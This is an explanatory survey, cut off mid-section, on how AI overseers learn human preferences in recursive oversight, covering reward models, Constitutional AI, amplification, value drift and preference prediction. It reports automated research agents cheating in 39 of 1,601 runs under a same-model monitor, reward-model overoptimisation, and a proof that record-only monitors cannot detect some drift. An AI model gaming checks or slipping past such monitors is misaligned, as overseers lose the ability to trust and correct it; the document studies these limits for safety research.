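# Secondhand preference knowledge and value drift in recursive AI oversight

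## How an AI overseer learns what people want

An AI overseer is an AI system that trains, corrects or approves another AI system by judging what it does. Developers use AI overseers when human judges are too slow or too costly, or when people can no longer tell good work from bad. The overseer is not one of the people whose wishes count, so it learns those wishes from text people wrote, ratings they gave, and the verdicts of earlier models. This is secondhand preference knowledge.

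In recursive oversight, an approved AI system helps supervise the next one, usually a stronger one, which then helps supervise its successor. Each step is a level, counted from the last judgment a person made directly. The basic component is the reward model, which scores outputs in place of the people who rated earlier outputs.

### From human comparisons to a reward model

People often find it easier to pick the better of two things than to score either one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a training method based on this, tested on simulated robots and Atari games. A contractor watched two clips of one or two seconds each and chose the better one, called them equal, or declined to compare them. The average choice took three to five seconds. A neural network then learned to give clips scores that predicted these choices.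 Later work on language models replaced the clips with pairs of answers to the same prompt.

The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of answers A and B. The predicted probability that a person picks A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and the formula gives a probability of about 0.82 that a person will choose A. Adding ten to both scores wouldn't change the prediction, because it depends only on the difference. Christiano and his co-authors compared the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate who will win.

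Training adjusts the scores using a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. If the person picks A, the penalty is −ln(0.82), or about 0.20. If the person picks B, it is −ln(0.18), or about 1.70, and the correction is larger too. If the two scores could be adjusted directly, a step of size 0.5 after the person picks B would lower A's score to about 1.59, raise B's to about 0.91, and reduce the predicted probability of A from 0.82 to 0.66. In a real network, the correction changes shared weights, so it also changes the scores of many answers that nobody has rated. This is why a reward model is useful, but it also means that a mistake in a few labels can spread.

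The score also doesn't distinguish weak preferences from strong disagreement. If 60 of 100 people choose A over B, the best-fitting score difference is ln(60/40), or about 0.41, whether all 100 are nearly indifferent or 60 are certain of A and 40 are equally certain of B.

### From the reward model to a trained system

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard three-step procedure for language models. First, developers train a model to follow instructions. Next, they collect human comparisons and fit a reward model to them, usually a language model with a small added layer that outputs a single number. Finally, they score the first model's answers with the reward model and adjust the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

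After the second step, people do little of the judging. In the experiments with robots and games, contractors gave feedback on less than one per cent of the system's interactions with its surroundings, and the learned score covered the rest. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) concludes that ordinary training from human feedback is already a step towards AI supervision, because the reward comes from a model rather than from a person watching at that moment.

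The score is still a proxy for people's approval, so a system trained hard enough against it can raise the score while real approval stalls or falls. This is called overoptimisation. Christiano and colleagues kept collecting comparisons during training so that people also judged the system's newest behaviour, which improved performance and prevented the system from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

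### AI labels and written principles

A human label is a person's judgment of which of two answers is better, and an AI label is the same kind of judgment made by a language model. Constitutional AI, developed at the AI company Anthropic, introduced AI labels for harmlessness, while crowdworkers still judged which answers were helpful.

The researchers started with an assistant trained on human ratings to be helpful, which therefore also tended to help with harmful requests. They gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. It answered each prompt, then criticised its answer under a written principle and rewrote it, for four rounds in all. A fresh model trained on the rewrites then gave two answers to each prompt. A separate feedback model received the conversation, the two answers marked (A) and (B), and one principle drawn at random from sixteen. One principle was to choose the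 answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The probabilities the feedback model assigned to the two letters became the label, so a pair could be labelled 70 to 30 instead of as a clear win for one answer. The rest of the training was the same as with human labels.

Bai and colleagues combined 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so about 57 per cent of the comparisons came from AI. They then used about 1.28 million prompts for reinforcement learning, most of them written by models.

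People still had several roles in this design. They wrote the principles, in a manner the paper calls ad hoc, and the worked examples that showed the feedback model its task. Crowdworkers also compared the finished assistants, and they rated the one trained on AI labels as less harmful than one trained on human harmlessness labels. That result should be discounted because the standard had changed between the labeling and the final test. The workers who supplied the older human labels had often rewarded evasive refusals, whereas those in the final test were instructed to prefer an answer that engaged and explained.

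A principle also leaves many judgments undecided. The phrase about a wise and friendly person, for example, does not specify what such a person would say about euthanasia or a neighbour's wifi password. The feedback model supplies those answers using secondhand preference knowledge, which comes from patterns in its training text.

Since late 2024, models have begun to supply the criteria too. Lambert describes the spread of rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria for a single prompt. In one published example, a request for five museum artifacts comes with ten criteria, including that the answer names exactly five and that each comes from a different culture. Language models typically write the rubrics and grade answers by them. Humans may then contribute only the instructions for writing rubrics and, for some tasks, a reference answer.

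### Oversight in levels

All these methods assume that someone near the start can recognise the better answer. Two proposals address tasks for which no unaided person can.

Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper, proposed iterated amplification. For example, an engineer might have to decide whether a 400-page design for a chemical plant is safe. She splits the question into smaller ones, gives each to a copy of an AI assistant, and combines the answers. The engineer and her assistants form an amplified overseer, which is slower than a single assistant but more capable. Developers then train a new assistant to reproduce the whole group's judgments in one pass, a step called distillation. In the next round, the engineer works with copies of the new assistant on harder questions. If amplification adds *a* to the system's ability and distillation loses *d*, each round gains *a* − *d*.

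In each round, the human divides a question into sub-questions, models answer them, and she weighs their answers. After distillation, a model also imitates her part, and copies of it do so without her. The trained system only approximates the ideal, which is a tree of people who can each consult further people, and critics doubt that the errors in each round stay small enough for the approximation to hold.

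DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved through a similar loop. A search through possible moves found better ones than the network's first guess, and the network then learned to predict the search's results. The rules of Go determine who has won, but a loop that learns human preferences has no such external check unless people return to provide one. Christiano aimed only for an assistant that tries to do what its user wants, and such an assistant can still be wrong about what that is. For example, if asked to paint a wall in its owner's favourite colour, it may choose the wrong shade of blue.

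*Scalable Agent Alignment via Reward Modeling* (2018), by Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind, proposed recursive reward modelling, in which humans still provide the labels but AI assistants help them. Suppose a user wants to train a system to write novels but cannot read thousands of drafts. Developers first use ordinary reward models to train assistants for smaller jobs, such as summarising a plot or checking the prose. The user compares drafts with the help of the assistants' reports, and these comparisons serve as labels for the novel-writing system's reward model. The finished system can then help evaluate a system trained for an even harder task.

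The proposal assumes that evaluating work is easier than producing it, and that helping with evaluation is easier still. A person gives the verdict at every level, but models take over the reading and checking that inform it. At the upper levels, she may be comparing reports on drafts she has never read. Her verdict is still a human label, but it can hardly be more accurate than the reports it is based on.

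### What laboratories do in 2026

Neither proposal is in use as a complete system, but models now do some of the judging, data writing and research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) states that frontier models help develop their successors. According to Lambert, Anthropic still trains its Claude models with Constitutional AI and revises the constitution, and OpenAI has trained reasoning models to consult its written behaviour policies. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that, with "minimal human intervention", fine-tunes models to reduce faults such as sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user.

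The most detailed case is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, devised training methods for ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy, and tested the methods on small open models. For each fault, the best method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Human researchers proposed ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method outscored the best human idea on all seven. Chen, Wen and Kirchner do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

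A smaller experiment in the same paper is closer to recursive oversight. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had already had some supervised alignment training. Opus 4.8 is slightly stronger than Sonnet 5, with a score of 158 against 156 on the capability index of the research group Epoch AI. Over about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than fifty datasets, and Petri, an automated tool that simulates adversarial conversations, scored the results. The best dataset had about 2,400 examples and brought the model to an alignment score of 65 per cent. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent.

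For comparison, Chen and colleagues cite roughly 300,000 preference pairs for the open model Tülu 3 and over 1.4 million human comparisons for Meta's Llama 2-Chat. Those models' training had to cover far more than ten faults, so the ratio is weak evidence about alignment as a whole. The 65 per cent figure is also the highest result on the same score that guided the search, which tends to inflate it. A gap of two index points does not show what happens when the overseer is much weaker than the system it corrects.

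Human judgment entered this work mostly in advance. People chose the ten faults, selected or built the tests, and set the rules on cheating, which models then enforced. In the main experiments, a monitor read the code before each training run. It was built on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the AI researchers it was checking. A later review confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. The authors caution that their agents were not trying hard to escape detection.

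The paper's wording also changed between versions. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the version on Anthropic's site, argued that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The retitled version refers to pre-specified benchmarks and drops the word "objective". The correction is right because a benchmark is a set of human decisions about what counts as failure, fixed when someone wrote it.

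There is no industry-wide figure for how much feedback now comes from models. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) traced by hand the models and datasets behind 15 model families and found 2,778 dependencies. It notes that preference training, once based on human annotation, now also uses AI feedback. But it counted links between models and datasets rather than labels, and makers of closed models disclose little about their training data. Some of the links form loops. For instance, Google's Gemini 2.5 was the judge in two of its own evaluations.

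### Error, staleness and the supply of human judgment

Some errors in an overseer's picture of what people want are random and average out over many judgments. A bias, such as a reward model scoring longer answers higher, skews judgments in the same direction each time, and more labels from the same source reinforce it. Errors can also pass between models unintentionally. Anthropic found that Claude 4 repeated falsehoods Claude 3 had generated, because text from the older model had ended up in the training data. The main question for recursive oversight is whether such errors shrink or grow from one level to the next.

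A snapshot is a set of human judgments that developers collect once and then treat as the permanent standard. Even an accurate snapshot can become outdated. Value change is a change in what people themselves value or prefer, while value drift is a growing gap between what people value and the standard that AI overseers apply. If people come to care more about privacy and the overseers' standard follows, values have changed but there is no drift. Drift can also happen while people's values stay the same, if repeated training shifts the standard. The Constitutional AI study contains a small example of drift. The researchers changed their minds about what a good refusal looks like, but a preference model trained on the earlier labels kept rewarding evasive answers.

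Fresh human input, meaning judgments collected after the overseer has formed its picture of what people want, can correct both problems, but it costs money. Chen and colleagues estimate that their automated researcher costs about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. This difference gives developers a strong reason to use as little human judgment as they can. How much they need depends on how fast errors build up, how fast people's values change, and at which level of oversight the new judgments enter.

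## What a human judge supplies that a learned model of preferences does not

AI labels save money only if the model does the job the human judge did. People who doubt that it can usually object that a machine can't really know what people want, an objection that combines at least four claims. First, a person has an authority over her own preferences that a model lacks. Second, people often work out what they want only when they meet a case, so no earlier record contains the answer. Third, behaviour doesn't reveal what someone wanted unless the observer already knows how she makes mistakes. Fourth, some errors don't show up in anything the overseer can read. A human overseer shares several of these weaknesses.

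### Authority over one's own preferences

A verdict has evidential authority if it is a reliable sign of some fact, and constitutive authority if giving it helps make that fact true. An exit poll can predict an election correctly and so be good evidence of what the voters chose, but only the votes have constitutive authority, because they determine who is elected.

A person's considered verdict about what she wants is evidence of her preference and also partly settles what that preference is. Suppose a homeowner looks at two samples of blue paint in daylight, thinks it over and picks the darker one. If a model had predicted the lighter blue, we would conclude that the model was wrong, not that she had mistaken her own taste.

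This authority has limits. She may have misread the label, and she may say next week that she never wanted the darker blue. Her authority also covers only preferences, not facts. People living near a chemical plant have some say over how much risk they will accept in return for jobs, but an engineer's opinion does not make the plant safe.

Many of the answers people give don't reflect a considered judgment. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched two datasets of human ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms, for cases where one person had rated the same or nearly the same item more than once. On three occasions, one rater saw an assistant answer "Hello" with a standard greeting, and scored the exchange 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another gave the maximum harm score to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls, and zero to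 a reworded version.

Survey researchers have documented non-attitudes, answers with no opinion behind them, since the 1960s. In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a rater's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, and classed 25 of them as non-attitudes. Because these 44 were the inconsistent cases, the proportion does not show how common non-attitudes are in general. A genuine preference tends to stay the same over time and under rewording, to predict what the person does, and to fit her related views, and an answer with none of these features is a poor basis for a decision.

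Another reason most human labels lack constitutive authority is that the labeler is usually judging on someone else's behalf. A contractor who compares two answers about chemotherapy, for example, is usually not the patient, so her label is only evidence of what patients want, as an AI's label would be.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, apply a similar distinction to organisations. Working out what an instruction meant requires information, and a model may be able to do it, but changing the instruction requires the authority of the principal, their term for the person or institution entitled to set a system's goal. They cite a case in which an Air Canada chatbot told a passenger, contrary to the airline's policy, that he could claim a discounted fare after his trip. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

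### Relatives who decide for patients

Medicine has long relied on secondhand knowledge of preferences, because someone has to decide for unconscious patients. Usually a relative decides, and in many countries the relative is supposed to choose as the patient would have. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this rule, known as substituted judgment, into a factual question about what the patient would have chosen and a moral claim that this choice is the right one. The relative has evidence about what the patient would have chosen, but no special authority on that question.

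Secondhand knowledge of what a person wants is often poor. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes an analysis of 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the people who would decide for them. Patients said whether they would want treatments such as a ventilator in various hypothetical situations, and surrogates predicted their answers. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a systematic review that found surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time, while tossing a coin would be right about half the time on such yes-or-no questions. Surrogates chosen by the patients did no better than next of kin assigned by law. Discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't significantly improve accuracy either. According to *I Wish I Knew*, the only apparent effect of these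 discussions was that fewer surrogates said they didn't know what the patient would want.

Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical tool that would predict a patient's choice from the choices of people of similar age, sex and background. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* argues that such predictions might well be more accurate than most relatives' predictions. Critics object that treatment should follow the patient's own values rather than correlations in a population. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* reviews this objection. A later proposal, to train a language model on the individual patient's writings and records, is meant to address it. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* defends that version but accepts that some of the criticism has merit.

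How much a predictor can offer depends on why the patient's choice matters. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, contrasts two ideas of autonomy. If autonomy is authenticity, meaning that the decision should fit the patient's values, a more accurate predictor serves it better, except for patients who are atypical of their group. If autonomy is sovereignty, meaning that the patient should make the decision, neither a predictor nor a relative serves it, because the patient has lost authority over the decision in either case.

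Like the relative, a human overseer of an AI system judges on behalf of others, but she has never met most of them. She is also only one person, and her own preferences may be in the minority. If 70 per cent of users prefer blunt answers to gentle ones, an overseer drawn at random has a 30 per cent chance of preferring gentle ones. In a random sample of 101 users, the chance that a majority prefers blunt answers is more than 99.9 per cent. A model trained on many people's ratings can draw on a sample of that size or far larger, which is the best argument for preferring it to a single human judge.

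The arithmetic assumes that both the sample and any errors in it are random. The errors in PluriHarms weren't random, since the less consistent half of the raters scored content about 13 points less harmful, on a 100-point scale, than the more consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Nobody has yet shown that removing these raters produces a better reward model.

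### Preferences that form on meeting a case

Asking people in advance fails if they don't yet know what they want. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, encountered this problem while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps software developers build automatic checks for language model outputs. The tool suggests criteria, the developer marks sample outputs good or bad, and the tool picks the checks that best match those marks. Some checks are code, and others are instructions to a language model acting as judge.

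Nine practitioners tried it for up to 40 minutes each. In the supplied task, GPT-3.5-Turbo read 100 tweets, picked out up to three well-known people or things from each, and described them. The participants' standards changed as they graded, which the researchers call criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of bad output they hadn't thought of, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns.

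Another participant had to decide what to do about hashtags. The model had instructions not to extract them, but some outputs listed "Nike" where the tweet had said "#Nike", and he hadn't considered whether that counted. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," he said. One participant admitted to marking outputs as bad only to stay consistent with earlier marks. The participants had to grade outputs to find the criteria they needed for grading.

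An overseer that had learned the original proper-noun rule perfectly would have kept rejecting outputs that both people who wrote the rule had come to accept. It would have been applying exactly what they had told it, so this isn't a failure of prediction in the usual sense.

The study was small, and its participants, all experienced developers, worked for less than an hour. Their criteria might have settled with more time, but Shankar and colleagues doubt it, because the criteria depended on the outputs and new outputs keep coming. They compare this to a court, where standards keep developing as cases arrive.

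Psychologists have found similar effects outside software. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) surveys decades of evidence that people partly construct their preferences while choosing. After a choice, people tend to value the option they took more and the one they rejected less, most often when their original preference was weak. They judge a medical treatment more favourably when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate, and their preferences can depend on whether they choose, rate or name a price. A preference label therefore depends partly on how the question was asked, and a reward model trained on pairwise choices may not match the ratings the same people would give.

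The evidence also weakens the case for human judges, because judgments formed on the spot can be unstable. A PRISM rater scored an assistant's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 points on one occasion and 54 on another. The answer can seem either balanced or evasive, and the score probably depended on which came to mind. A fresh judgment of this sort is no more reliable than an old one. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) asks how much of the drift in such studies is a real change of standard and how much is a reaction to the particular outputs shown. It also notes that language models, like people, create criteria to suit the outputs they are judging.

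So models can also revise standards in the light of cases. The difficulty is revising them as the people concerned would. A model could in principle learn to predict those revisions from records of how graders changed their minds. But current models have trouble even when someone states the new standard outright. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), reversing a grading criterion reversed the verdict in only 16.8 per cent of cases with one set of answers and 32.2 per cent with another.

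### Why behaviour alone does not determine a preference

Even a complete record of what people do would leave room for doubt about what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine an observer who already knows what a person would do in every situation. They describe the person in two parts. A reward function, R, gives the value she places on each action in each situation. A planner, p, turns those values into behaviour, and it includes all her skill, bias and error. Her policy, π, is what she actually does. The three are related by

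p(R) = π

The observer knows π and wants to find R, but p is unknown as well, so there is one equation with two unknowns.

If a woman orders tea every time she visits a café that serves tea and coffee, at least three explanations fit her choices perfectly.

| What she values | How she chooses | What she orders |
|---|---|---|
| Tea 1, coffee 0 | Takes the drink she values most | Tea |
| Tea −1, coffee 0 | Takes the drink she values least | Tea |
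| Tea 0, coffee 0 | Orders tea whatever she values | Tea |

In the top row, she is a rational tea drinker. In the middle row, she is anti-rational, meaning that she dislikes tea and reliably acts against her own wishes. In the bottom row, she has no preferences and orders from habit. An assistant that accepted the middle account would predict her order correctly every day but bring her coffee instead, believing that this helped her.

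Armstrong and Mindermann show that all three accounts can be constructed for any behaviour. The rational account assigns a value of 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else. The anti-rational account reverses the signs of both the values and the planner. The habit account uses a planner that produces the observed behaviour regardless of the values. That planner is compatible with every possible reward function, so behaviour alone rules none of them out. Watching the woman in more cafés wouldn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer can predict her everywhere.

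The reversal also works on the Bradley-Terry formula. If the earlier example's scores of 2.0 and 0.5 become −2.0 and −0.5, and the sign in the exponent is reversed to represent people who tend to pick what they like less, the predicted probability that a person picks the first answer is still 0.82. No number of comparisons can therefore distinguish the two versions. Developers exclude the reversed version when they write the formula, by assuming that people mostly choose what they prefer.

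Scientists often settle such ties by taking the simplest theory, but the paper's main result is that this doesn't work here. The paper measures simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward function. Reversing both signs in a sensible account barely lengthens the program, so the sensible account and its opposite are about equally simple. The three accounts in the table are simpler still. Any account that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and a few extra lines of code turn a description of the behaviour into any of the three, so they are close to the shortest accounts possible.

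A realistic account is longer because it has to specify how strong each human bias is. In one experiment, for instance, irrelevant numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the realistic account is longer and give supporting arguments. The rest of their argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the realistic account is a single character.

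People nevertheless judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. If a man walks into a glass door, everyone assumes he didn't mean to. The theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions" they did not learn from observation. A human judge applies these assumptions without anyone having to write them down.

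But not everyone shares her assumptions. The paper cites research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. It also cites a study of the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles. People in the study disagreed about the rational choice, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

A language model can learn much of this from text, where people often mention slips, temptations and regrets. The theorem still strictly applies, because writing is behaviour too, and the reader has to assume that writers mostly mean what they write. But developers can build in this modest assumption, and human readers make it as well. The problem of interpretation gives a human overseer an advantage only where her assumptions are closer to those of the people concerned.

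### Crediting feedback to what the evaluator believed

Human errors are easier to correct when they come from a mistaken view of the facts. In a 2017 simulation, a robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes thought it had done so when the hand was only in front of the ball, and they rewarded the wrong behaviour. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes interpreting such feedback as a judgement of what the evaluator believed she saw.

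They describe behaviour as a set of features, each present to some degree. The evaluator's score adds up the features, each multiplied by the value she places on it:

score = sum of (believed strength of feature × value of feature)

The behaviour's true worth has the same form, but uses actual strengths instead of believed ones. Suppose a successful grasp is worth 10 points to her and a hand in front of the ball is worth nothing. If she mistakes a hand in front of the ball for a grasp, she awards 10. An ordinary reward model learns that putting a hand in front of the ball is worth 10, but an overseer that has access to her belief learns that grasping is worth 10 and can withhold the reward until the hand grasps the ball.

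The evaluator's scores can still be ambiguous about how much she values each feature. Suppose she gives 10 points to every video in which she believes the hand grasped the ball and lifted it, and sees no other kind. Values of 7 for grasping and 3 for lifting fit her scores, and so do 3 and 7. If the hand can also grasp without lifting, the overseer doesn't know how many points a grasp alone should get. The overseer could learn this from her score for a video in which she believes she sees only a grasp. If grasping and lifting always occur together, the overseer needs only the total, so the ambiguity doesn't matter. Lang and Forré prove that, in general, the ambiguity disappears if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations that the evaluator has believed she was seeing.

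The method assumes that the evaluator values features consistently and errs about what happened. This is the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann found missing, and it rules out the anti-rational reading. The method also requires a description of her beliefs, which nobody has in full. The paper shows that a broader model can replace the exact one if it can represent every set of values and scores that the exact one allows, and it suggests building such a model from the internal representations of large AI systems. The proposal is theoretical and has no experiment to support it. If it worked, a model that interpreted a person's feedback could serve her better than one that took her ratings at face value.

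### Errors that leave no mark in the record

Correcting for the evaluator's mistaken belief requires access to the facts she missed. Proposition 1 in Li and colleagues concerns cases without that access. They define a system's record as everything the system can read: its inputs, internal states, outputs and logs. The system has drifted if the goal it is pursuing differs from the standard its principal set. A monitor certifies the system only if it reports "no drift" in every run without drift and never in a run with drift.

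Suppose two runs could produce identical records even though the system drifted in only one of them. A monitor that reads only the record would give the same output for both runs, so it would be wrong about at least one. Adding more monitors that read only the record would not solve this, because each would have the same limitation.

Li and colleagues give the example of a software agent told to update a particular service, which it reaches through an alias, a kind of forwarding address. The agent receives identical responses in two runs, even though the alias leads to the right service in one and a different service in the other. Similarly, a complete-looking citation in an academic paper reads the same whether or not the cited work exists. Early in 2026, about one in 277 biomedical papers cited a work that did not exist.

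An AI overseer's picture of human preferences can go out of date without the overseer detecting it. A model might be trained on a million ratings from 2024 in which patients favour hearing bad news plainly from an AI system. Patients may still prefer this, or they may now want a doctor to tell them first. If no sign of a change has reached the model, its verdict will be the same in either case, and a panel of models trained on the same ratings will confirm it.

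The proposition doesn't show that indistinguishable pairs exist in any particular system. Li and colleagues say that anyone applying the result must establish this for their deployment, and that extra information can make a pair distinguishable. The software agent's ambiguity would disappear if it could check the authenticated identity of the service behind the alias. In the medical example, a steady flow of complaints might be enough.

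The proposition rules out certainty, but it allows for monitors that are usually right. If one run in a thousand with a given record has drifted, a monitor that always reports "no drift" for that record is right 999 times in a thousand. Statistical monitoring can still be useful where people have tested its error rate against reliable outside labels.

The proof also doesn't show that the missing information must come from a person. A program can expose an invented citation by searching the literature. The proof doesn't assume that the monitor is a computer, so a human inspector who saw only the log would fail in the same way. When Li and colleagues call human judgment "ineliminable", they rely on the earlier argument from authority, whose separate premise is that people or institutions must authorise the goals of systems meant to serve people.

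A person with outside information can still miss an AI's errors. Li and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better than people alone but, on average, worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. People overlooked some of the AI's mistakes and changed some correct answers to wrong ones. Lang and Forré cite experiments in which language models led evaluators with little time or expertise to think that answers and programs were better than they were.

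Preferences do differ from citations in one respect. Whether patients still want plain speaking is a fact about patients, so the outside information needed to settle it has to come from them. It doesn't have to come through a human overseer, because a model can read surveys, complaints and votes.

### What a perfect predictor would lack

Better technology could reduce some of the losses from replacing a human judge with a learned model of preferences, but not all of them. One way to separate the two kinds is to consider a hypothetical model that predicts, without error, the verdict any person would reach on any case after thinking it over. Any loss that remains even with this model is one that better technology could not reduce.

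A model that predicted human judgments perfectly would largely remove the difficulty with new cases, because its predictions would include a grader's later decision to relax her rule about proper nouns. It would also handle the medical example, since perfect prediction would require information about what patients now think. The loss from using current models instead of human judges is therefore a matter of degree, though perhaps a large one, because today's records contain few examples of people changing their standards. Errors of this kind cannot be detected from a fixed record, but developers can change what goes into the record, and an isolated human overseer would make the same mistake.

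Perfect prediction would not solve the problem of interpretation, because Armstrong and Mindermann's argument starts with an observer who can already predict everything. This limit applies in principle to every observer, human or not, so replacing a human observer with a model doesn't create it.

Authority is the only thing necessarily lost when a model replaces human judgment. Even a perfect prediction of someone's decision is not her decision, and she keeps the right to change her mind. But this authority belongs to the people whose preferences are at issue and to those entitled to decide for a group. A contractor paid to rate answers for strangers has little of it, so the choice between her and a model depends mostly on which is more accurate.

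## How well models predict human judgments, and where they err

Researchers test a model's accuracy by having it predict people's answers that it hasn't seen. A raw score means little on its own, because a model can do fairly well by always guessing the most common answer. People also aren't fully consistent, so researchers often ask the same people the same questions again later. The share of answers that stay the same is the retest rate.

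### Predicting one person's answers

The strongest favourable result for individuals comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), a study since revised to use the model Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewed 1,052 US adults about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a widely used questionnaire on subjects such as politics, religion and family. They also took a personality test and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated these measures.

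The researchers gave the model information about one participant and told it to answer as that person would. They withheld the answers the model had to predict, and removed questions that overlapped with the interview or with each other.

| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy on the General Social Survey |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Model with demographic facts such as age, race and party | 60.4% |
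| Model with the interview | 69.4% |
| Model with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The model's best score is 92 per cent of the retest rate, but always guessing the most common answer gets 75 per cent of that rate without any information about the individual. A fairer measure is how much of the gap between that guess and the retest rate the model closes. It closes two thirds of the gap (13.5 of 20.2 points) with the interview and survey answers, but only about a twentieth with demographic facts alone.

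The retest rate is a benchmark that a predictor can exceed. Suppose a woman gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question 88 per cent of the time and slips at random otherwise. Two of her answers will match about 79 per cent of the time (0.88² + 0.12²), but a predictor that always gave her usual answer would match her 88 per cent of the time.

Some of the model's success came from finding answers in the transcript. In the interviews, participants stated the answer to about one scored question in ten, and gave a basis for inferring it in about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

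The interviews didn't help with the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's predictions missed people's choices by 0.29 on average when it had the interview and survey answers, and by 0.27 when it had only demographic facts. Guessing the sample average missed by 0.28, and people's own choices differed by 0.21 when they repeated the games. The model's predictions were too close to the choices that earn the most money. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express but not how they act on them when money is at stake. An overseer that has learned mainly from what people say could make the same mistake.

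### Digital twins and unfamiliar questions

A digital twin is a model set up to answer as a particular person would. In an early test, twins built from people's answers to more than 500 questions matched those people's responses 88 per cent as often as the people matched their own when asked again. The test used well-known surveys and experiments, which may have been in the model's training text.

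In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same people back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes on topics including hiring algorithms, privacy, luxury goods and the sharing of misinformation. The researchers calculated accuracy as one minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale's range. If someone answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answered 6, the twin scored 0.83.

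The twins' accuracy averaged 0.748, compared with 0.746 for a model given only 14 demographic facts, 0.734 for a model given no personal information, and 0.629 for random answers. The hundreds of extra answers given to the twins added almost nothing to accuracy. They helped a little more with telling people apart. On a given question, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' averaged 0.20, compared with 0.15 for demographic facts alone.

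The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because they differ in their questions, models and measures. Park and colleagues also repeated one of Peng's checks, which compares a simulated person with both the real person and the model's generic default. Given only demographic facts, the simulation matched the default 75 per cent of the time and the real person 61 per cent. Given the interview and survey answers, it matched the default 64 per cent of the time and the real person 73 per cent. With those answers, the model did predict individuals, but on the usual subjects of social surveys rather than on Peng's new material.

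*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested models by having them fill in personality questionnaires on behalf of particular people. Most of the models stayed close to how people score in general, and the paper points out that a low average error therefore doesn't prove that a model has captured any particular person.

### Predicting a whole population

An overseer for a product with millions of users often needs to know the prevailing view more than any one person's, and models predict the prevailing view much better than individual views. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview. Each of 555 US participants rated the appropriateness of 50 scenarios from 0 to 9, and the models estimated the average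 ratings.

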